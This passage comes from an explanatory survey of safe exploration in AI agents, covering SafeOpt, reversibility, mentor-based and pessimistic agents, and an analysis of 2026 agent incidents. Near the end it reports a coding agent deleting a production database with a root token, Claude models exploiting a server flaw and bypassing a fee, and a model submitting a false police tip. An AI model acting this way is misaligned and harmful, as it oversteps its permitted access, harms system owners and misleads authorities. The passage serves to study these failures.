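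- One could plan with an average of all the possible environments. But suppose a door on the way home is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. On average, this looks like a door that opens on half of all attempts, so a persistent agent would always get through. In reality, it has a 50% chance.

Enforcing the proper definition exactly is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in all cases would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof uses one of these, 3SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true".

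Moldovan and Abbeel turn the puzzle into a map. The way home has one stage for each clause, and each stage has three rooms, one for each part of the clause. An agent can leave a room only if that part of the clause is true. The agent starts at the far end and considers every assignment equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment leaves a usable room in every stage, which means the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether the agent has a chance could therefore solve 3SAT quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and many real maps may be much easier.

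Their practical algorithm instead computes a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home, by planning in the average environment and subtracting a penalty for uncertain moves. In their grid experiments, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt for a move that works with probability q. Suppose the door is 80% likely to be unlocked. In the average environment, the agent always gets through eventually, taking 1.25 attempts on average. Each attempt has a penalty of 0.32, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home is 60%, compared with a true chance of 80%. If the agent's beliefs are right, the estimate is never too high, so the algorithm never accepts an unsafe plan, though it rejects some safe ones.

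The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover, using a real map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. With no safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater. When the algorithm required a 98% probability of being able to return, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much as it did with no requirement. At 70%, the reduction was 11 times as large. Requiring a way back can therefore make exploration more productive where there are traps, although a very strict requirement gives up much of the benefit.

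### Three checks for each state

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt to an agent that has to travel between its tests. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. The algorithm certifies a state s only if it passes three checks:

1. It is safe by SafeOpt's certification rule, applied to states instead of settings.
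2. It is reachable: one move from a certified state leads to s.
3. It is returnable: some path leads from s back to the states that were already certified, and every state on the path passes the first check.

Suppose a rover moves among six squares, each labelled with its height. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A: height 3 | B: height 3 | C: height 5 |
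| D: height 1 | E: height 2 | F: height 1 |

The rover knows the heights but not how firm the ground is. Firmness must be at least 0, and it changes by at most 1 between neighbouring squares. The rover starts on A, which is known to be firm.

A measurement on A gives a lower bound of 1.2 on its firmness. The neighbouring squares B and D must then have a firmness of at least 0.2, so both pass the first check. The rover can also reach both in one move. It can return from B, which is at the same height as A. From D, it would have to climb two levels to A, or climb one level to E and continue from there. It doesn't yet know whether E is firm, so D fails the third check. SafeOpt would have allowed a test on D at this point.

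The rover drives to B and measures a lower bound of 1.5. This shows that C and E are firm. C fails the second check because it is two levels above B. E passes all three checks because the rover can drop one level to reach it and climb back. D now passes too, because the rover can return from D through E to B.

A measurement on E then gives a lower bound of 0.6, which isn't enough to certify F, where the ground could be as soft as −0.4. Unless better measurements raise the bound at E to 1, the rover will end with A, B, D and E. D was never a trap, but the rover could not rule that out before it measured B.

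Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything that passes the three checks, up to the chosen accuracy. The seed must meet one more condition than in SafeOpt: the agent must be able to travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. The conditions on smoothness and measurement still apply.

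They also tested the effect of removing each check, using a simulated 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater. Without the return check, the algorithm soon reached a state with no safe path to its next measurement. Without the safety check, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The full algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. These runs used the customary confidence multiplier of 2, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

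Murali and colleagues keep the three checks but replace the Gaussian process with a local average that takes much less computation to update. On another map of Mars, this reduced the computing time for exploration from 10.7 seconds to 0.8. Their method had no safety violations, compared with one for the older method. They also report certifying 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the older method, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so the 1,979 can't be a simple count of certified squares.

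For a general agent, the main weakness of returnability is that it depends on how the designers describe a state. In these grids, a state is a position, so a rover that crushes a rare rock and drives home still counts as having returned. Adding the rock to the description would fix this case, but the designers would have to anticipate it. A description that included everything would make return impossible, because the battery would be lower and the clock would show a later time. The designers have to decide which changes matter, much as they have to decide what the safety function measures.

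### Learning to undo

A learner can also estimate reversibility from experience. *Learning to Undo* describes a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and others that estimates it from the order in which states occur. If whole eggs always come before broken ones, breaking an egg is probably irreversible. If two states occur in either order about equally often, the agent can probably move between them.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combines a simpler estimate of reversibility with a way to undo actions. For each action in each state, the program records how often the agent gets back to that state within a few steps, and it reduces the reward for actions after which the agent rarely does. Separately, if an action turns out much worse than expected, the program returns the agent to its previous state.

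This was tested in two small worlds. In the first, an agent crosses a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff. The number of falls per episode dropped from 2.2 to 0.004. In the second, a taxi with 500 possible states picks up and delivers a passenger. The number of illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode fell from 110 to 0.07.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the undo. In both worlds, the agent did slightly better with the undo alone than with the full method. With only the reversibility score, it did slightly worse than an ordinary agent and fell off the cliff more often. The taxi agent used the undo about 111 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agent took illegal actions. This suggests that it kept making the same mistakes and the program kept cancelling them.

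The experiments therefore show how useful it is to undo actions when a way to do so already exists. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to restore the previous state, which can be hard to provide in real systems. In the first world, an agent that falls off the cliff returns to the start even without their method, so mistakes there were never permanent.

### Classes of software actions

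Software is a more promising place for an undo, because programs can save copies and keep histories. Two schemes from 2026 sort the actions of AI agents by what can happen afterwards. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

| Class | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | None needed |
| Exactly reversible | Creating a file | Delete it |
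| Compensable at a cost | Booking a ticket | Cancel and pay a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting data with no backup | None |

Zhai and colleagues consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the new instructions conflict with a ticket the agent has already booked, somebody has to pay the cancellation fee. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully carry them out. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". This follows directly from their definitions, but it matters in practice because even a better planner can't unsend an email, so developers have to improve the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

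When an agent's instructions change partway through a task, one algorithm finds the earliest costly or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and redoes the work from there. In 1,008 runs with a language model and simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting over, and it wasted about a fifteenth as many steps.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate actions on a five-level scale from R0 (changes nothing) to R4, the class for disclosures and for any action the system doesn't recognize. They allow the rating to depend on the details of the action, since the same database tool can read a table or destroy it. For an action to count as exactly reversible, it has to meet three requirements:

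- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Draft ratings, made with AI assistance, cover 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, 31 were rated exactly reversible and 115 were in the highest class, R4. One of the two authors then reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. People who want to rely on such classes therefore have to check them for their own systems.

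### What an undo leaves behind

An undo can restore only what somebody recorded, and restoring it can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files a second person had edited after the agent. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second person's work. A program that merged the versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added later.

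Other effects are outside the record. Deleting a message, for example, doesn't make its readers forget it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own memory, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It describes rollback as the rarest capability it covers, and undoing outside effects as rarer still. Most of the systems in the survey could not return to a known good state after a bad record led to an irreversible action.

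Someone also has to notice a wrong action while it can still be undone. A backup that expires after 30 days can't fix an error found after six months.

### The cost of a ban

Given these limits on undoing actions, a designer might forbid any action that lacks an undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Before an agent changes anything, a program searches a hand-written list of remedies for a way to reverse the change. It blocks the action if it finds no remedy or if the remedy scores too low.

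The rule improved average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and company. In the airline tasks, it helped four of the six models, with gains of 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model with the best airline score did worse at all three companies, and its score in the shop fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Perhaps a weak agent makes many bad bookings that are worth blocking, while a better agent mostly loses the ability to do what customers want. Kang and colleagues caution that the scores don't directly measure how much harm the rule prevented, so the gains might not reflect better safety.

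A ban can also cause irreversible losses. If an agent refuses to book the last seat on a flight because the ticket is non-refundable, someone else may buy it.

Asking for approval is less restrictive than a ban, but it takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Simply asking before every change would have led to nine fewer requests, so the classes did not reduce interruptions.

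Saving a copy before each change can make some actions reversible, but not all. Waghmare and Sufi found 59 cases in the recordings where an agent had added text to a file. In 15 of them, the file was private enough for restoring a saved copy to count as a full undo, and all 15 were restored exactly in a simulation. For files like these, engineers can supply the reset that SafeOpt assumes, and an agent can learn by trial and error. An agent gets only one try at a payment or a message to a stranger, so it has to know beforehand whether the action is acceptable.

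## Asking for help, pessimism and abstention

When the conditions SafeOpt relies on don't hold, an agent can still ask a mentor what to do, plan for the worst world it considers plausible, or decline to act in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have proved theorems about all three approaches, but those theorems require other conditions.

### A mentor who does all the exploring

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their own proof that an agent which tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. When Mentee needs information, it lets a mentor choose the next action instead of experimenting on its own. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

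Deciding when to ask is difficult. Mentee assigns a probability to each possible environment and to each policy the mentor might be following. It then calculates the expected change in these probabilities if the mentor acts for one step, two steps, and so on. For example, if two environments are equally likely and the mentor's next move will reveal which one is real, the expected information gain is one bit. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when the expected gain is larger.

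Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of asking falls to zero and its expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting large information gains forever. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse. Like asymptotic optimality, this standard doesn't penalize an agent for having fallen into a trap.

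In a test on a simulated grid of 100 cells, each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

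Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. This is partly because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment. If a mentor always avoids a corridor that ends in a pit, Mentee learns that the mentor does this, but doesn't raise its estimate of the danger. It may then go in without asking if it estimates that the corridor is probably a short cut. In the grid test, Mentee initially gave every cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, which was probably enough to keep it away from cells the mentor had not visited.

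### Evidence from what the mentor avoids

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, has the agent treat the mentor's choices as evidence about danger. The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent considers a finite number, N, of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it. Kosoy also assumes that the mentor is "sane", which means two things in every state:

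- The mentor never takes an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with at least some small probability ε.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
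2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that are still in play. If the mentor would sometimes take this action in this state under every one of them, the agent takes it.
3. If the mentor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.
4. It updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis whose probability has become very low.

The check in step 2 works because a sane mentor takes only safe actions, so any action the mentor sometimes takes must be safe.

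This solves the Heaven or Hell problem by delegating once. The mentor would never take action A under the hypothesis that A leads to Hell, or action B under the hypothesis that B does, so the agent delegates the first step. If the mentor takes A, the agent discards the hypothesis that A leads to Hell and takes A by itself from then on.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy from the start, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts as regret. If the agent looks about H steps ahead, its total regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of steps it delegates to its mentor like H^(1/4). Looking 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 but the number of delegated steps by only about 10. The agent can also end up performing much better than its mentor, who may only rarely choose the best action.

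The main drawback is that both bounds grow at least like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so considering 100 times as many hypotheses makes them at least 1,000 times larger. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis, but with 100 equally likely hypotheses and a cut-off of one in 10,000, the chance of this is at most about 1%.

### When occasional questions are not enough

In a large world, an agent has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this can fail even if similar situations carry similar risks. If the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in some worlds its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

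Suppose an agent faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and always has the same two actions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe, and the other's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe. The mentor knows the result of every toss, but the agent may ask only 100 questions.

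The agent can learn the right action in at most 100 sections. It has to guess in the others, and it is wrong in about half. A wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 495,000 wrong actions. Its chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is about four in a million.

The difficulty is that the mentor's policy contains 10,000 unrelated facts. Knowing the exact limit on how fast the risk can change wouldn't help, nor would knowing the whole sequence of situations in advance.

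Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore add the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family includes a policy for every possible pattern of choices between two actions. The family of policies in the example has a VC dimension of 10,000. The family "take action 1 above some cut-off and action 2 below it" has a VC dimension of 1. With a limited VC dimension, there must also be some randomness in which situations arise, so that nobody can pick exactly the ones that would fool the agent. (A stricter measure of simplicity makes this unnecessary.)

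### Local generalization

The agent also needs a rule for carrying an answer from one situation to another. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Local generalization is the assumption that, for any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

If the agent does in situation s what the mentor would do in situation s′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

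This lets the agent combine two methods. It learns to predict the mentor's actions from past answers, including answers to some questions it asked at random. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If that situation is more than a distance r away, it asks the mentor instead. The predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the added risk of each mistake to L · r. With 20 mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.0001, the total added risk is at most 0.2%.

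Plaut, Zhu and Russell choose r based on the number of steps, so that as that number grows, the total added risk and the proportion of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

The assumption resembles SafeOpt's smoothness condition, but SafeOpt needs a value for the Lipschitz constant L, and the agent that asks for help never uses one. The agent only has to find the nearest earlier situation, so the theorem holds as long as some finite L exists. The assumption also covers only actions that the mentor would take somewhere, so the risk of other actions can change arbitrarily abruptly.

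Not needing L is a limited advantage, however. The agent behaves the same way whether L is 1 or 100, but the bound on its added risk is 100 times larger when L is 100. An engineer who doesn't know L knows that the risk will shrink as the number of steps grows, but can't calculate it for a run of a given length.

A suitable distance also has to exist, and the agent has to be able to compute it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually have similar cancer risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good distance has to treat the two spots as very different. They argue that recognizing unfamiliar situations is easier than constructing a full description in which distances are meaningful. But they acknowledge that their theorem in effect assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

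### The price of high dimension

An agent with work to do must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. In their later paper (2026), Plaut and colleagues extend the result to an agent that collects rewards in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but follows a separate path. So if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

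The proof builds on the earlier result. Suppose the agent faces T steps and a situation consists of n numbers. The total chance that the agent's mistakes take it somewhere worse than the mentor would have gone is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most T^(−1/(2n+2)). Such a departure can cost at most the reward from all T steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound on total regret of

T · T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

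The bound on the number of questions is of the same order as the bound on regret. Dividing both by T shows that the average regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many states and irreversible changes.

The convergence can be extremely slow. To halve the bound on average regret, T has to grow by a factor of 2^(2n+2).

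| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Factor by which T must grow to halve the bound | Bound on average regret after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 0.32 |
| 10 | about 4 million | 0.53 |
| 20 | about 4 × 10¹² | 0.72 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, and the largest possible average regret is 1. In a million steps, the agent would ask up to about 100,000 questions with n = 2 and up to about 720,000 with n = 20, so with n = 20 it could depend on help in most steps.

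This rate is so slow because covering a space with many dimensions takes many examples, not because mistakes can be permanent. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for a similar problem in which every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

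Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can handle situations that never recur and doesn't need a list of possible worlds. But it learns only from the mentor's answers, not from the rewards it receives, so the theorem guarantees only performance close to the mentor's.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

A mentor can also set the precedents for an agent that is wary of anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models. The agent selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

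The following example has two actions and four world models. The last two columns give the expected future reward of each action.

| World model | Probability | Press the button | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over all the models would press the button, because the expected reward is 0.80 for pressing and 0.48 for waiting. An 85% pessimistic agent would also press it, because models 1 and 2 are enough to cover 85% and pressing earns at least 0.8 in both. A 95% pessimistic agent has to include model 3, where pressing earns nothing, so it would wait. A 99% pessimistic agent has to include all four models. Both actions then have a worst case of zero, so the agent hands the decision to the mentor.

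The agent may also ask for help when some action has a positive worst case. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that model than the agent's own worst case by more than a random amount, the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking falls to zero and that the agent's expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's. As with Mentee, the two are compared from the agent's current position, and the theorem doesn't give a time by which this happens.

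### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before and that a program could recognize from the agent's history and its next action, within chosen limits on time and memory. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause E, so either the mentor causes E first or E never happens. This holds even if the designers never define E or think of it.

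The proof reverses the argument behind the "Try Everything" lemma. It uses a second world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero instead of maximal as in the lemma. Until E happens, both worlds produce the same observations, so the second stays about as plausible relative to the real one as it was at the start. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the second world among the models it considers. The agent's worst case for causing E is then zero reward, so it chooses another action or asks the mentor.

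The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of the second world. If w is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, they need a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor takes every action can help, because the evidence makes the real world, and with it the second world, more probable before the agent takes over.

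This protection also applies to harmless events that have no precedent, so a very pessimistic agent may leave the first use of a new tool to the mentor. The protection also depends on what the mentor has already done. If the mentor once spilled a litre of a chemical, the event "a spill" has a precedent, so the theorem no longer covers it, but it still covers "a spill of more than 100 litres".

Cohen and Hutter prove that pessimism doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. In their example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern that the evidence makes more than 99% certain, and that people very often overlook such patterns. But they cite experiments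 by Gaskett in 2003 in which pessimism did more harm than good in agents that always assumed the worst possible outcome, so the choice of β matters a good deal.

Bengio and colleagues use a related idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They search for plausible hypotheses that predict a high risk from a proposed action, and use them to bound the probability that the action would violate a given safety specification. A separate program could then block the action if the bound is too high. This can let harmless new actions through, which the theorem on precedent can't guarantee. But someone first has to specify what counts as harm, and the bound doesn't cover anything they leave out.

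### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut point out that it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor, and that help may arrive only after the agent has had to act. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either abstains or commits to the policy it learned earlier, which does well on the one fully familiar input. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows as inputs get less familiar.

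They prove that an agent must be cautious from the first round. Suppose the first input is at distance 2 from the familiar one with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible distance adds 1 to the average, so the average distance is infinite. If L is 1 and the reward for committing falls as steeply as L allows, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. So does an agent that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then commits without looking at the distance.

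But caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000, and L is 1. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, the reward falls by 1 per unit of distance, so committing to any of these inputs loses 999. The agent can't tell which world it is in without committing. If it never commits, it misses out on 1,000 in the first world, and if it commits even once, it loses 999 in the second. If the distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, both losses do too, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

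Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that learns safely in a limited sense. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside the ball. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. From then on it abstains in that cube.

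This is almost the reverse of SafeOpt's rule, because the algorithm commits inside the ball unless it has certified the cube as harmful. Suppose committing earns 0.5 at the familiar input and L is 1. With a safety threshold of zero, SafeOpt would at first stay within half a unit of the familiar input. With a million rounds, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm would commit at distances of up to about 13.8, where it could lose about 13 in one round. It can risk this because the loss is small compared with the reward available over a million rounds.

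The regret bound has two main terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret from learning inside the ball is at most T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions. The regret from abstaining outside the ball is at most T times the proportion of inputs that fall there. Both terms grow more slowly than T if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the second can be large for a long time. Suppose the proportion of inputs beyond a distance r is 1/r. Over a million rounds, the agent would abstain on about 7% of inputs because they fall outside the ball. Halving this proportion would require doubling the radius, which takes a million times as many rounds.

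Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single loss in their model can be offset if T is large enough. That is reasonable for money but not for a death, which later successes can't make up for. They suggest that a model with inescapable traps might represent such errors better. Their algorithm also needs to know L, unlike the agent that asks for help.

### A hazard the mentor doesn't see

In the earlier example of the corroding pipe, a mentor who doesn't know about the corrosion keeps choosing the usual temperature. Under Plaut and colleagues' theorem, the agent matches the mentor's record, so it would have about the same chance of bursting the pipe. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, because a mentor heading for an irreversible accident isn't sane in the required sense. Cohen and Hutter's theorem limits only the agent's actions. A pessimistic agent might refuse to keep the usual temperature and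 ask for help, but the mentor would then choose that temperature again.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the mentor, whose small risks can add up over many steps. They suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no nearly safe mentor exists.

A mentor can still be useful without understanding every hazard. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions, even ones they wouldn't recognize as dangerous, because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. Such a person could be safe to imitate despite being a poor judge of an agent's plans, which favours asking a mentor what they would do over asking whether a plan is safe.

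The mentor also has to answer before the situation changes. In these models, the agent asks, receives the answer and acts within a single step. A driver who gets half a second to take over from a self-driving car doesn't meet this requirement.

### A prior that omits the truth

Mentee, Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent all need the real world to be among the ones they consider. Even a 99.9% pessimistic agent can brake a car too late on ice if none of its world models includes icy roads. Cohen and Hutter can avoid this by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs exactly. Any version that runs on a real computer has to leave out most of those worlds or approximate the calculation.

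The other two methods replace this condition with different ones. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a family of policies that includes the mentor's. If the mentor's policy is outside the family, the agent may keep making mistakes in situations it treats as already learned. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs the right value of L. In the million-round example, if the reward can fall ten times as steeply as the engineer believes, the largest loss inside the ball is about 138 instead of 13.

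### When waiting is the dangerous choice

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm would abstain when an unfamiliar object appears on a motorway, where doing nothing could cause a crash. Engineers could define abstaining as handing over to an emergency braking system, but they would need evidence that the braking system is safe in situations the agent doesn't recognize.

A pessimistic agent judges waiting by the same worst-case standard as any other action, as in the example with the button, so it doesn't assume that inaction is safe. If every option could be disastrous in some plausible world, it asks the mentor. If no mentor can answer in time, the worst cases are all equally bad, and the theory gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

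## Software agents on live systems, judged by the conditions

Researchers have studied mentors and pessimism mostly through theorems and small simulated grids, but companies already let language models write code, browse the web and run commands on live computer systems. SafeOpt's theorem doesn't cover such general agents, but its conditions help explain what went wrong in several incidents from 2026.

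### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is separate from the live system. The agent misused a root token for Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. A root token is a credential with very broad powers.

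The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway deleted the live production database and all its volume-level backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Crane writes that some customers cannot operate their businesses without the software.

The company got its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary from three days earlier, mentions "significant data loss", which probably describes the situation before the recovery.

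### Which condition failed

Staging is about as good a safe seed as software can offer, because it is designed so that mistakes there do little damage. But a clean record in staging is evidence of safety only for actions whose effects stay in staging, and a command sent with a root token can affect systems far outside it.

The agent also had no measurement to show that it was approaching a limit. Even a perfect count of the remaining records would have gone from normal to zero in one step when the database was deleted.

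Similarity between actions would not have helped, because a command that deletes a test database can differ from one that deletes the live database by a single identifier.

The deletion failed the reversibility condition. PocketOS had backups, so an engineer might have classed the deletion as reversible, but the same call deleted the backups too. Backups make an action reversible only if the action can't destroy them. The data came back, so some copy must have survived elsewhere, but the agent had no grounds for counting on that, and the customers still lost 30 hours.

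The lack of an undo did more than the other three failures to turn a mistake into a disaster. A backup that the token could not access might have limited the damage to a short outage. But inadequate backups do not explain why an agent with a task in staging acted on the live system.

### Obeying the safe set

SafeOpt also relies on the learner testing only settings in the safe set. The theorem doesn't need to list this basic condition, and the algorithm always meets it because it chooses every test from the certified settings. On the one-dial machine, setting 8 has a higher value than any setting SafeOpt can certify, but it is never a candidate for testing.

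A language-model agent usually gets its limits in words, often in the same text that describes its task. It can leave the safe set because it misunderstands where the limits lie, or because it understands them and acts anyway. An unsafe action can therefore come from an error in the safe set or from a departure from it, so

P(at least one unsafe action) ≤ δ + q

where δ is the probability that the safe set wrongly includes an unsafe action at some point in the run, and q is the probability that the agent leaves the set at least once. SafeOpt has a q of zero, and all its mathematics serves to keep δ small.

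For a software agent, q can easily account for most of the risk. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving the safe set at each step, and half of the actions outside the set are unsafe. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action is about 39% even when δ is zero, so more accurate confidence bounds would not lower it.

### A false tip and several workarounds

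On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about what its Claude models had done on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, a model could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. In another, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

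Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. SafeOpt instead settles for the best setting it can certify as safe. A persistent agent would treat the edge of the safe set as another restriction to work around.

The most widely reported case came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip through the page's form. The tip claimed a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that it never reached investigators.

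This agent may well have obeyed its instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. An agent given a list of prohibitions may do anything the list omits, whereas SafeOpt tries only settings it has certified as safe. Adopting SafeOpt's default would be safer, but an agent limited to actions somebody had already approved could do very little on a page it had never seen.

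According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that stating targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that vague tasks come up every day in real use.

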